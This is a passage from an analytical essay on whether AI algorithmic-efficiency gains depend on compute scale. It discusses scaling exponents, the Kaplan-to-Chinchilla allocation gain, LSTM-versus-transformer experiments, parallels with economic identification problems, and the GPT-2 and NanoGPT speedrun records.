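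| The loss floor | Grows, then becomes infinite | The old curve flattens while the new one keeps falling |
| Performance above a threshold only | None below the threshold | Curves that coincide and then separate |

Ho and colleagues use separate multipliers for parameters and data, written here as A_N and A_D. Because C ≈ 6ND, the product of effective parameters and effective data is A_N × A_D × C/6. A developer who splits compute optimally between parameters and data can therefore reach the same loss with the new methods as with the old methods and A_N × A_D times the compute. The gain is A_N × A_D at every scale, as the multiplicative form requires.

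This no longer holds if developers keep a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. Suppose model size limits performance and a new method doubles effective parameters. Matching it with the old method would take twice the parameters and twice the data, and so four times the compute. In general, the compute gain lies between A_N² and A_D², and it changes with scale as the balance between the two sources of loss shifts.

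A better rule for splitting compute between model size and training data can also produce a scale-dependent gain, even if every exponent in the loss formula stays the same. Under Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, model size grows as C^0.73 and training data only as C^0.27. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes the original Chinchilla formula is correct and derives the compute saved by switching from the Kaplan split to the best one. The calculated saving is about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19 and 3.4x at 10^22. The actual saving is uncertain because, for many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer followed.

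A change in the scaling exponent can favour either large or small models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The reverse is harder to notice, because a developer who tests only on small models will reject a method that does worse at small scale but improves faster with scale and overtakes the alternative on larger models.

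**The loss floor.** No method can go below the irreducible loss E, but some methods have a higher floor, for example if the model can use only the last few words. Suppose an old method's floor is 0.1 above a new method's, and both approach their floors as power laws in compute with the same constant and an exponent of 0.1. When the new method is 0.5 above its floor, the old one must get within 0.4 of its own floor to match it, which takes 1.25^10, or about 9, times the compute. When the new method is 0.2 above its floor, the factor is 2^10, or about 1,000. Once the new method reaches the old method's floor, the old method can't match it with any amount of compute.

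Training on human feedback and training for reasoning may help only above a minimum scale. Epoch AI suggests that both would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as developers have the compute to use them.

### How one innovation can look like steady progress

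A change in the exponent matters most for the residual, because it can look like continuous innovation. Suppose reducible loss is a × C^(−p) with an old method and b × C^(−q) with a new one, where C is compute and q is greater than p.

A new model with compute C has a reducible loss of b × C^(−q). The old method needs compute C′ to match it, where

a × C′^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

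C′/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

The gain grows with compute because q/p is greater than one. If C* is the compute at which the two lines cross, the formula simplifies to

gain = (C/C*)^(q/p − 1)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead expresses the gain as a function of the old model's compute, so the gain grows as C^(1 − p/q). The two formulas give the same number for any pair of matched models.

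Suppose p is 0.10, q is 0.15 and the crossing point is 10^16 FLOP. The gain is then the square root of C/10^16, which is 10x at 10^18 FLOP, 1,000x at 10^22 and 10,000x at 10^24. A company training at 10^24 FLOP gains a thousand times as much from the same innovation as a group training at 10^18.

Now suppose that frontier compute grows exponentially at the rate g. The gain grows exponentially too, at the rate

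r = (q/p − 1) × g

If compute grows 4x a year, the gain in the example doubles every year. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method will report that algorithmic efficiency doubles annually, even if nobody has invented anything since the switch. The identity r = τ/β − g gives the same result. With only the new method in use, reducible loss falls at the rate τ = qg, so the measured rate r depends on which method is the baseline. Setting β to the old exponent p gives r = (q/p − 1) × g, while setting it to the new exponent q gives zero.

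In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues calculate that efficiency grew 22,000-fold while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Since 22,000 is roughly 10^6 raised to the power 0.72, a single innovation that raised the exponent from p to q would account for the whole gain if q were about 1.72 times p, and a smaller increase would account for part of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accordingly proposes that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most measured progress.

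### Why historical data cannot separate the explanations

Suppose first that the exponent is fixed at p and methods improve steadily at the rate r:

ln(L − E) = constant − p × (ln C + r × t)

Suppose instead that everyone already uses the new method and no further innovation occurs:

ln(L − E) = constant − q × ln C

If log compute rises by exactly g a year, reducible loss falls at the rate p × (g + r) under the first equation and q × g under the second. These rates are equal whenever r = (q/p − 1) × g. The two equations then fit every model on the trend equally well, so adding more models from the trend can't show which equation is correct.

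They do differ on models that combine one year's methods with another year's compute. The table continues the example with p = 0.10, q = 0.15, compute that grows 4x a year, and reducible loss set to 1.00 in year 0.

| Methods | Compute | Loss with steady innovation | Loss with one past innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Year 5 | Year 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Year 5 | Year 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
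| Year 0 | Year 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Developers rarely train the models in the last two rows. They have little reason to spend a large budget on outdated methods, and in earlier years nobody had today's budgets.

In Ho and colleagues' dataset, models from the same year differ in compute, and this variation could in principle reveal a change in the exponent. But comparing these models works only if the small and large ones use equally good methods, an assumption that Whitfill questions.

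In Ho and colleagues' comparison of equations on the corrected data, model 7, which has fixed exponents, did slightly worse than model 15, whose exponents can change over time, and model 13, which gives transformers their own exponents. But cross-validation mostly tests the equations on language models for which time and compute rose together. The equations would make similar predictions there even if they disagreed strongly about a modern method used with little compute. The similar errors and model 13's small lead are therefore weak evidence about whether exponents are fixed.

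Ho and colleagues' other evidence for fixed exponents was the poor fit of model 14, in which all progress comes from changing exponents. But the published formula barely lets the exponents change. Each exponent is a constant plus a coefficient times the logarithm of the year. If "year" means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The fitted coefficients, around 0.001 to 0.01, would then change the exponents by less than 0.0001. Raising an exponent from 0.04 to 0.06 would take a coefficient of nearly 4.

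Model 14 also forces the curves for different years to cross at a fixed reference size for models and datasets, so a steeper exponent would predict worse performance for models below that size. Its poor fit is evidence against this equation, but not against changing exponents in general. Model 15 uses the same formula for its exponents, which may be why nearly all of its estimated progress came from effective parameters and data.

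A switch to a steeper exponent could still be visible in the historical trend, because loss would begin to fall faster after the switch. Ho and colleagues found faster progress after the start of 2017, which could be explained by a steeper exponent for transformers or by faster invention.

The problem affects more than one dataset. Anson Ho writes for Epoch AI that statistical estimates tend to assume there is no scale dependence, while direct comparisons between models have too little good data to identify it reliably.

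### The same problem in economics

Economists met a closely related problem when they tried to estimate more than the overall rate of technical change from their data. They also wanted to estimate its bias, meaning whether it was improving the efficiency of capital or of labour faster, and the elasticity of substitution between the two. This elasticity is the percentage rise in the ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of capital. A high elasticity means firms can easily replace workers with machines.

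Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that we cannot identify both the elasticity and the bias from a single economy's time series without further assumptions. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, explain that even with a complete record of everything observable in the market, the same data could have come from a different production function with any elasticity or bias we choose at the observed points.

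A common production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, shows why. When firms pay each input its marginal product, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income grows at the rate

((σ − 1)/σ) × (growth of capital per hour worked + x)

where x is the growth of capital's efficiency minus the growth of labour's efficiency. Suppose that capital per hour grows by 2% a year and the income ratio falls by 1% a year. An elasticity of 2/3 with no bias fits these figures exactly. An elasticity of 0.5 also fits if labour's efficiency grows one percentage point a year faster than capital's, and an elasticity of 2 fits if it grows four points faster.

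The equation for AI, τ = β × (g + r), has the same structure. In both cases, the analyst observes one growth rate and knows how fast the input grew, but must infer both the response to the input and the rate of technical change. A change in the compute exponent also has a counterpart in growth accounting. *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change* (Feder, 2026) distinguishes the neutral effect of technology, which corresponds to Solow's residual, from a directional effect that captures changes in output elasticities.

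Economists can get around the theorem by assuming more about the production function or the path of technical change. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to find conditions under which they could recover both quantities. They got the best results by estimating the production function together with the equations for what firms pay each input, especially when they measured all variables relative to a common baseline.

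Stewart and Li applied this approach to Canadian data for 1961–2012 with less success. They found several combinations of elasticity and bias that were each a local best fit, and they could not clearly distinguish the effects. They concluded that their results illustrate the theorem rather than overcome it.

Wrong assumptions can also distort the residual. In *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (2012), León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman show that imposing the wrong form of technical progress can substantially bias estimates of both the elasticity and productivity growth. Estimates for AI make an assumption of this kind when they fix the exponents. This lets researchers calculate a rate of progress, but the calculation doesn't test whether the exponents are in fact fixed.

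AI researchers can run experiments that economists can't. An economist can't rerun Canada's 1961 economy with the capital stock of 2012, but an AI researcher can train an old architecture with more compute than its inventors had, or a modern one with very little.

### When the form is a good approximation

Even if the gain depends on scale, it may change little over a narrow range of compute. When q/p is 1.1, a tenfold difference in compute changes the gain by a factor of 1.26, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most published estimates. When q/p is 1.5, the factor is 3.2, so treating the gain as constant is useful only for models with very similar amounts of compute. Over a million-fold range, the factor is about 4 when q/p is 1.1 and about 1,000 when it is 1.5.

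The form also has some theoretical support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites work that treats the structure of the data as the main influence on scaling exponents, and experiments in which exponents barely differed between architectures or optimisers. If the data determine the exponent, better architectures can only shift the curve. But this argument is weaker for estimates that count better training data as algorithmic progress, because better data could change the exponent.

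The multiplicative form is adequate for comparing methods at similar amounts of compute if the exponent comes from methods close to those in use. It can also extrapolate the performance of the best models as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, because steady innovation and a steeper exponent imply the same performance along that path. It is unreliable for predicting what a small developer could achieve with frontier methods, or what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In the example with exponents of 0.10 and 0.15, applying the gain measured at 10^24 FLOP to a developer with 10^18 FLOP would overstate that developer's compute saving a thousandfold.

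## Experiments on whether efficiency gains change with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025 and later revised with new figures, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had calculated from historical data. They first measured individual innovations in small models, but the gains were far too small to explain that figure. They then trained old and new kinds of language model at several sizes and compute budgets to see whether the gains grow with compute.

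### Removing innovations from a small model

In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a system with an older or simpler one and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach's team did this with a small modern transformer, measuring how much extra compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss. They tested changes to the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), the learning-rate schedule, the encoding of word order, and the normalisation steps that keep the network's internal values in a stable range.

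Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 2x. In the first version of the paper, the largest gains were around 2x each, from the optimiser Adam and a newer form of normalisation, and no tested change reached 4x. In the revised version, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9x, about two thirds as large on a logarithmic scale. One possible reason for the shortfall is that several of the changes make training more stable, so a model that already has one benefits less from another.

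The team added estimates from other studies for innovations they had not tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenisers. Even if these gains multiply fully with the measured 7.9x, the total is about 76x, nearly 300 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. That estimate could be too high, or the small-scale experiments could have missed many small improvements. The team investigated a third possibility, that some innovations save much more compute at larger scales.

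### Training models of several sizes

For the scaling runs, Gundlach's team trained a modern transformer, an older "retro" transformer and an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced. The retro transformer is the modern one with four later changes undone. The LSTM uses settings that predate the transformer. The team trained each model at several widths from 32 to 256, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

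The team trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They tuned the learning rate at several model sizes and used the trend to set it for the others. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each amount of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP.

The revised version reports the exponents below. The last column follows from the rule that the gain grows as C^(q/p − 1), where q is the new method's exponent and p is the LSTM's.

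| Model | Scaling exponent | Growth in the gain over the LSTM for each tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | – |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 2.1x |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 2.4x |

The two transformers have nearly parallel curves. With these exponents, the modern recipe's advantage over the retro one would not quite double if compute increased a millionfold. Transformers trained with Adam and with plain gradient descent also had similar slopes. The multiplicative form therefore describes most of the tested changes fairly well, but not the switch from LSTM to transformer.

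Part of the growth in the LSTM gap appears without a long extrapolation. According to the first version, the LSTM needed 6.3x as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26x as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The fitted exponents imply similar growth. Reducible loss falls from 3.4 to 2.5 between those two points, which takes about 98x as much compute for the LSTM and 27x as much for the transformer. The gap should then widen by a factor of 3.6, from 6.3x to about 23x.

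The transformer's slope also agrees with independent work. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokeniser and slightly different data. The LSTM's slope has no comparable check because the team found very little research on how LSTMs scale.

### The gain from Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation

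The second scale-dependent innovation in the study is a better division of compute between model size and training data. Gundlach's team derived this gain from the original Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it. For a budget C divided by the Kaplan rule, the gain is C over the compute that the best division would need for the same loss:

gain = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × (28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.51

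The terms inside the brackets are the losses from limited model size and limited data under the Kaplan rule. The exponent 6.51 is 1/β for the original Chinchilla fit, and it converts reducible loss back into compute. The first term shrinks quickly as C rises, while the second shrinks slowly because the Kaplan rule adds little data. The table gives the results of the formula and the Kaplan rule at four compute budgets.

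| Training compute | Parameters under the Kaplan rule | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain from the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.7 million | 1 billion | 560 | 2.6x |
| 10^19 FLOP | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 23 | 1.0x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 41 billion | 40 billion | 1 | 3.4x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 0.1 | 18x |

At the smallest budget, the rule gives a model that is too small for its data. At around 10^19 FLOP, its division of compute between model size and data happens to be close to the best one, and at larger budgets its models are increasingly too large. The gain therefore shrinks and then grows, roughly as the square root of compute at very large budgets.

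This pattern follows from the two rules, but its size depends on the fit. Repeating the calculation with the Chinchilla refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a gain of 2.2x at 10^22 FLOP and about 8x at 10^24. Developers also didn't follow the Kaplan rule exactly. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas the rule would have recommended about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens for the same compute. Under the team's own constants, the best split between parameters and tokens would have needed 3x less compute than GPT-3's actual split and 11x less than the Kaplan rule's. The formula therefore probably overstates how much real developers gained from the switch.

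### The extrapolation to 3,360x

To compare their results with Ho and colleagues' estimate, Gundlach's team extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the historical trend's value for a notable model in 2023. In the revised version, the total gain over the LSTM at that compute is 3,360x. Switching from the LSTM to a Kaplan-style transformer and from Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation accounts for a factor of about 1,270, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The scale-independent innovations together contribute only about 2.6x. The first version gave a total of 6,930x, with 89% from the same two changes.

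A gain of 3,360x is about 81% of Ho and colleagues' 22,000x on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisers or many small innovations. Because the 22,000x figure is a very uncertain extrapolation, rough agreement with it adds little support for either estimate.

The estimated gains from the two scale-dependent changes are also less independent than the decomposition suggests. The team did not train a Kaplan-style transformer. They estimated its curve by using the allocation formula to make the retro transformer's measured curve less efficient. The formula's gain therefore cancels when we multiply the two gains, leaving the extrapolated gap between the LSTM and the retro transformer. If the formula overestimates the allocation gain, the total stays the same, but more of it should be attributed to the architecture.

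The 88% also includes the advantage the transformer already had in the smallest models. In the first version, the retro transformer was 4.7x as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP. Dividing 1,270 by 4.7 leaves a factor of 270 that appeared only as compute grew, or around 70% of the total in logarithmic terms. This figure is approximate because it combines numbers from both versions.

### How much the total depends on one slope

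By the usual rule C ≈ 6ND, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP therefore requires extrapolating the transformer's curve nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The LSTM's curve must extend about three orders of magnitude further, because an LSTM would need thousands of times more compute to match the transformer.

Small errors in the slopes matter a great deal over such distances. The modern transformer's exponent and the LSTM's differ by 0.026. Gundlach's team tested the sensitivity of their results by raising and lowering this gap by 25%, using two ways of anchoring the LSTM's line. The published totals match a calculation in which the line pivots near 10^16 FLOP in one case and at 1 FLOP in the other.

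| Exponent gap | LSTM exponent | Total gain, pivot near 10^16 FLOP | Total gain, pivot at 1 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% smaller | 0.0735 | 485x | 17x |
| As fitted | 0.067 | 3,360x | 3,360x |
| 25% larger | 0.0605 | 35,860x | 2.16 million x |

The wider range probably overstates the uncertainty. Pivoting the line at 1 FLOP changes the LSTM's predicted reducible loss at 10^17 FLOP by more than 20%, which would put it far from the experimental results. The narrower range, which keeps the line close to the data, still runs from 485x to 35,860x, a factor of 74.

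The share due to scale-dependent changes varies much less than the total. If the other innovations contribute about 2.6x throughout, the share is 84% at a total of 485x and 91% at 35,860x. Among the innovations in the study, the switch away from the LSTM would dominate even if the extrapolated total were several times too high.

Using an irreducible loss of 1.7 instead of 1.9 barely changes how fast the gain grows, because it lowers both exponents by a similar proportion and the growth depends on their ratio. The irreducible loss would matter more if it were higher for the LSTM than for the transformer. The team fitted a separate value for each architecture and found values close to 1.9 for all three, but models with losses above 4 provide little information about an irreducible loss near 2.

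### Whether the LSTM was a fair baseline

The LSTM has one layer at every size, while the transformers grow from 2 layers to 16 as they become wider. At a width of 256, the LSTM's recurrent layer has only about half a million weights. Most of its other parameters are in the table that maps 50,257 tokens to vectors, as are most of the parameters it gains as it widens. A much larger LSTM would have its parameters divided differently, so the slope in these tiny models may not continue. Gundlach's team chose one layer because it beat two layers at the smallest and largest sizes they tried, and because it agreed with earlier recommendations.

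Training sequences were only 128 tokens long, which could understate the transformer's advantage, since that advantage is greater with long contexts. But training also passed error signals back through the LSTM 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder for the LSTM to learn connections across the whole sequence.

Tuning can also change the result. The team first followed older advice to train the LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the fitted exponent, getting the same reduction by scaling up would take about eight times as much compute. An equal improvement at every size would shift the LSTM's line without changing its slope, but a setting that hurts larger LSTMs more would make the slope too shallow. The team acknowledge that more extensive tuning could narrow the gap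 or even change the scaling relationship. As an example, they cite plain gradient descent, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training transformers until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

### Other comparisons between architectures

Earlier studies seemed to show that architecture has little effect on scaling exponents. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) found that better models shifted the error curve without changing its exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani et al., 2022) reached a similar conclusion for machine translation after comparing transformers with a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

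These findings conflict less with the scaling runs than they appear to, because both studies measured how error falls with the amount of training data, while the compute exponent also depends on how loss falls with model size. In the notation of the Chinchilla formula, the compute exponent is β = pd/(p + d), where p is the parameter exponent and d is the data exponent, so β can change while d stays the same. With the refitted value of d, 0.366, a fall in p from 0.35 to 0.20 would lower β by about 28%, the same proportion that separates the transformer from the LSTM. Bansal and colleagues also did not test a pure LSTM. Still, their results and those of Hestness and colleagues make it unlikely that every architectural improvement changes the exponent, which fits the nearly parallel curves of the retro and modern transformers.

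*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) provides some independent support for a difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale. In its experiments on speech models, transformers were less efficient than LSTMs at small sizes but more efficient at larger ones. The efficiency gain from switching to transformers therefore depended on scale, rising from below 1x to above 1x as models grew. The exact slopes may not carry over to text, however.

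Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several innovations at two scales. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each innovation's compute-equivalent gain from the number of steps a model using it needed to match the final loss of an unmodified model. They had classified the innovations in advance as compute-independent, with similar benefits at every scale, or compute-dependent, with benefits mainly at large scale.

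| Innovation | Predicted type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| These three combined | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

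The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model only doubled in size. This loss of about half in logarithmic terms is inconsistent with a constant gain, although Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that the innovations helped at both scales. FlashAttention provides a rough check on the noise because it reorganises the same calculation to run faster on a chip, so its gain in FLOP should be 1x. Its measured gain of 1.06x suggests errors of several percent, much less than the decline in the combined gain.

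The two attention methods were more useful at the larger model size, as predicted, but their reported gains are inconsistent with the reported losses. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model. By the study's definition, sparse attention's gain should exceed 1x, but the published figure is 0.96x. Multi-query attention has a similar but smaller discrepancy. The losses suggest that sparse attention's gain grew even more with model size than the published gains show, although two model sizes and training runs that stopped well before convergence can't establish a trend.

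Sanderson and colleagues also estimate the transformer's gain from the results in the paper that introduced it. In English-to-German translation, the best earlier system used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of 23x. In English-to-French translation, a larger transformer matched a combination of several convolutional models with about 50x less compute. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach's team extrapolated a gain of 91x for 2017. The translation gains are two to four times smaller but of the same order, which modestly supports the extrapolation, given that the tasks and the older models differ.

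### Mixture-of-experts models

Evidence on newer methods suggests that scale-dependence extends beyond the switch from LSTMs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without a matching increase in compute per token. Gundlach's team took a 2x gain from earlier research and treated it as constant across scales.

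*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers that both find a gain that grows with compute but disagree about its size. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7x over ordinary transformers at 10^22 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski et al., 2024) estimates 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Because the gain grows with compute and the higher estimate is for a budget a hundred times smaller, the disagreement is larger than the difference between 7x and 20x. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain.

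Replacing 2x with 7x in the decomposition would raise the total at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3,360x to about 11,800x, and the scale-dependent share to about 97% in logarithmic terms. The new total is closer to Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, but it assumes that typical 2023 models used mixture-of-experts designs and used them well. Sanderson and colleagues also note that a mixture-of-experts model needs memory and fast communication for all its parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use, and a FLOP count leaves out these requirements.

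### Data filtering

Some methods may lose their value as compute grows. Forethought reports that, in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, filtering training text helped at small compute budgets but helped less at larger ones, until the best choice was not to filter. This is probably because a small training run can use only a fraction of the available text, so it gains by using the best of it. A large run may run out of filtered text and have to repeat it, while the rejected text still contains useful information.

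This finding supports Patel and Han's suspicion that careful filtering matters less for large models than for the small ones they tested. The evidence at intermediate scales is mixed. Gundlach's team cite a large comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Its creators claim a 10x gain for their best collection, but most common web datasets in the comparison were within 3x of one another. Gundlach's team also cite theoretical work by Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in which ideal selection of examples makes loss fall faster than a power law, so the gain from selection would grow with scale. Whether filtering helps or hurts large models may therefore depend on what it removes and how much text remains.

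### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has probably contributed more to progress in reasoning than any other recent method, yet researchers know the least about how its gain changes with scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that its scaling laws remain largely unpublished. Forethought knows of no study that gives the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning as a function of FLOP.

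The method may need a minimum scale because it reinforces successful attempts, so a model must succeed sometimes before it can learn. If a developer samples 64 attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will solve only about 0.6% of problems at least once, while a model that succeeds once in ten will solve nearly all of them. Forethought also cites findings that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones under this kind of training. These results suggest that the gain grows with scale, but they don't show whether it keeps growing once models are large enough to learn.

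Reinforcement learning would be difficult to test directly because it comes after pre-training and other stages, each of which affects how well it works. An experimenter would have to vary or control all of them. Reinforcement learning may also matter most for skills beyond the training tasks, and researchers have no agreed measure of that generalisation.

### Existence and size

Cunningham and colleagues describe the work by Gundlach's team as evidence that progress is "scale-biased", and cite yearly gains in pre-training efficiency of about 1.5x at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. They still use the multiplicative form to calibrate their own model. They point out that if this form is wrong, capability may respond differently to algorithms than to compute, and scaling laws would then show only the response to compute.

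The evidence that some gains depend on scale is close to conclusive. One clear exception is enough to refute the multiplicative form as a general rule, and the evidence for exceptions comes from different methods, research teams and directions of change. If we accept a Chinchilla-type formula, the allocation gain follows by arithmetic from any of the published fits. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 3,360x total depends on the slope of one LSTM design in very small models, and the revision alone halved the first version's total.

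A larger LSTM experiment could test that slope. If the fitted exponents hold, an LSTM trained with about 10^20 FLOP should match only a modern transformer trained with about 10^18. If the gap stops growing at the reported 26x, the same LSTM should match a transformer trained with nearly 4 × 10^18. The two predictions differ by about 13% in reducible loss, enough to measure. The run would need less than a hundredth of the compute of the 2023 models the team extrapolated to.

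## How the measured rate depends on the target, the baseline and the compute budget

When gains vary with scale, an analyst can get very different rates of algorithmic progress from the same models, depending on the target performance level, the old method used as the baseline, and the compute budget used for the comparison.

### Retraining to a fixed target

The simplest way to avoid fitting a regression is to pick a past result and retrain newer models until they match it. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later image classifiers until each reached AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, and counted the operations this took. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year.

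The result still depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes over the training data, so the last 0.3 percentage points took almost a third of its compute. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. The newer models' learning-rate schedules mattered too. Many first matched AlexNet exactly when the schedule cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. Replacing the sudden cut with a smooth decline often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, although final accuracy hardly changed.

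Hernandez and Brown also collected gains for other targets.

| Result to match | Newer system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image classification | EfficientNet | 44x | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| ResNet-50, image classification | EfficientNet | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq, translation | Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT, translation | Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
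| AlphaGo Zero, the board game Go | AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five, the video game Dota 2 | A later rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

The figures for Go and Dota come mostly from single research groups over short periods, so they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Image classification improved at almost the same rate at both levels of accuracy, as the multiplicative form predicts. Translation improved much faster. The older translation systems were LSTMs and the newer one was a transformer, and the gain from that switch appears to grow with compute.

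The gain from that switch depends heavily on the target loss. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at 7.9x for a loss of 5.3 and 29x for a loss of 4.4.

With a fixed target, each innovation also counts only once. After everyone has switched to transformers, the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 stops falling until someone finds another improvement. If the target moved along the compute frontier instead, the measured gain from transformers would keep growing.

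But a fixed target leaves out all the progress that came before anyone reached it. Hernandez and Brown think their 44x may strongly underestimate progress in image classification because AlexNet, which set the target, was itself a large advance. They suggest that an earlier game-playing method, DQN, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that first beat top professionals. Nobody would run that experiment, so estimating such a gain requires extrapolating a scaling law whose exponent is uncertain.

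### Hardware and algorithms in the GPT-2 records

GPT-2 is a popular target for language models. Cunningham and colleagues say algorithms cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold, but they give no source for the figure. The closest public record comes from nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its headline figure is a fall in cost, which includes the effect of better hardware.

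Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* puts the cost of training GPT-2 at $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each, and the cost of training nanochat at $73, for about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target was GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 evaluations, rather than its loss, according to a summary by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to many causes, including better chips and faster software.

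By his figures, the original run took 5,376 chip-hours and the nanochat run took about 24, a fall of about 220x. The remaining factor of 2.7 in the fall in cost comes from renting chips at $3 per hour instead of $8. The 220x still includes some hardware progress, because an H100 does more work per hour than a TPU v3. Byrnes roughly guessed that all hardware improvements together accounted for 6x of the fall in cost, which leaves 100x for everything else, or 1.9x a year. He attributed another 2.5x to engineering optimisations. If these only made the same operations run faster, FLOP fell by about 40x, or 1.7x a year.

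Later nanochat runs were faster. Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists a 2.76-hour run, which would cost $66 at the same hourly price, about 650 times less than the original. A 2.6-hour run would raise the ratio to 700. The 700x that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to algorithms may be an updated version of this cost ratio, which includes hardware gains.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives cleaner evidence because the hardware stays the same. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Switching from eight A100s, the previous generation of chip, to eight H100s halves the starting code's time from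 90 minutes to 45, according to a copy of the contest's page at Ecosyste.ms.

Better use of the chips explains only a little of the early progress. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the contest's records by type. Over the first ten entries, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes, a 5.8x speed-up. Three steps mainly made the same calculation run faster: spreading the optimiser's work across chips, upgrading the programming framework and using lower-precision numbers. Together they contributed about 1.3x. The other steps, mostly changes to the optimiser and architecture, contributed about 4.3x.

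### Whether small-scale progress has been slow

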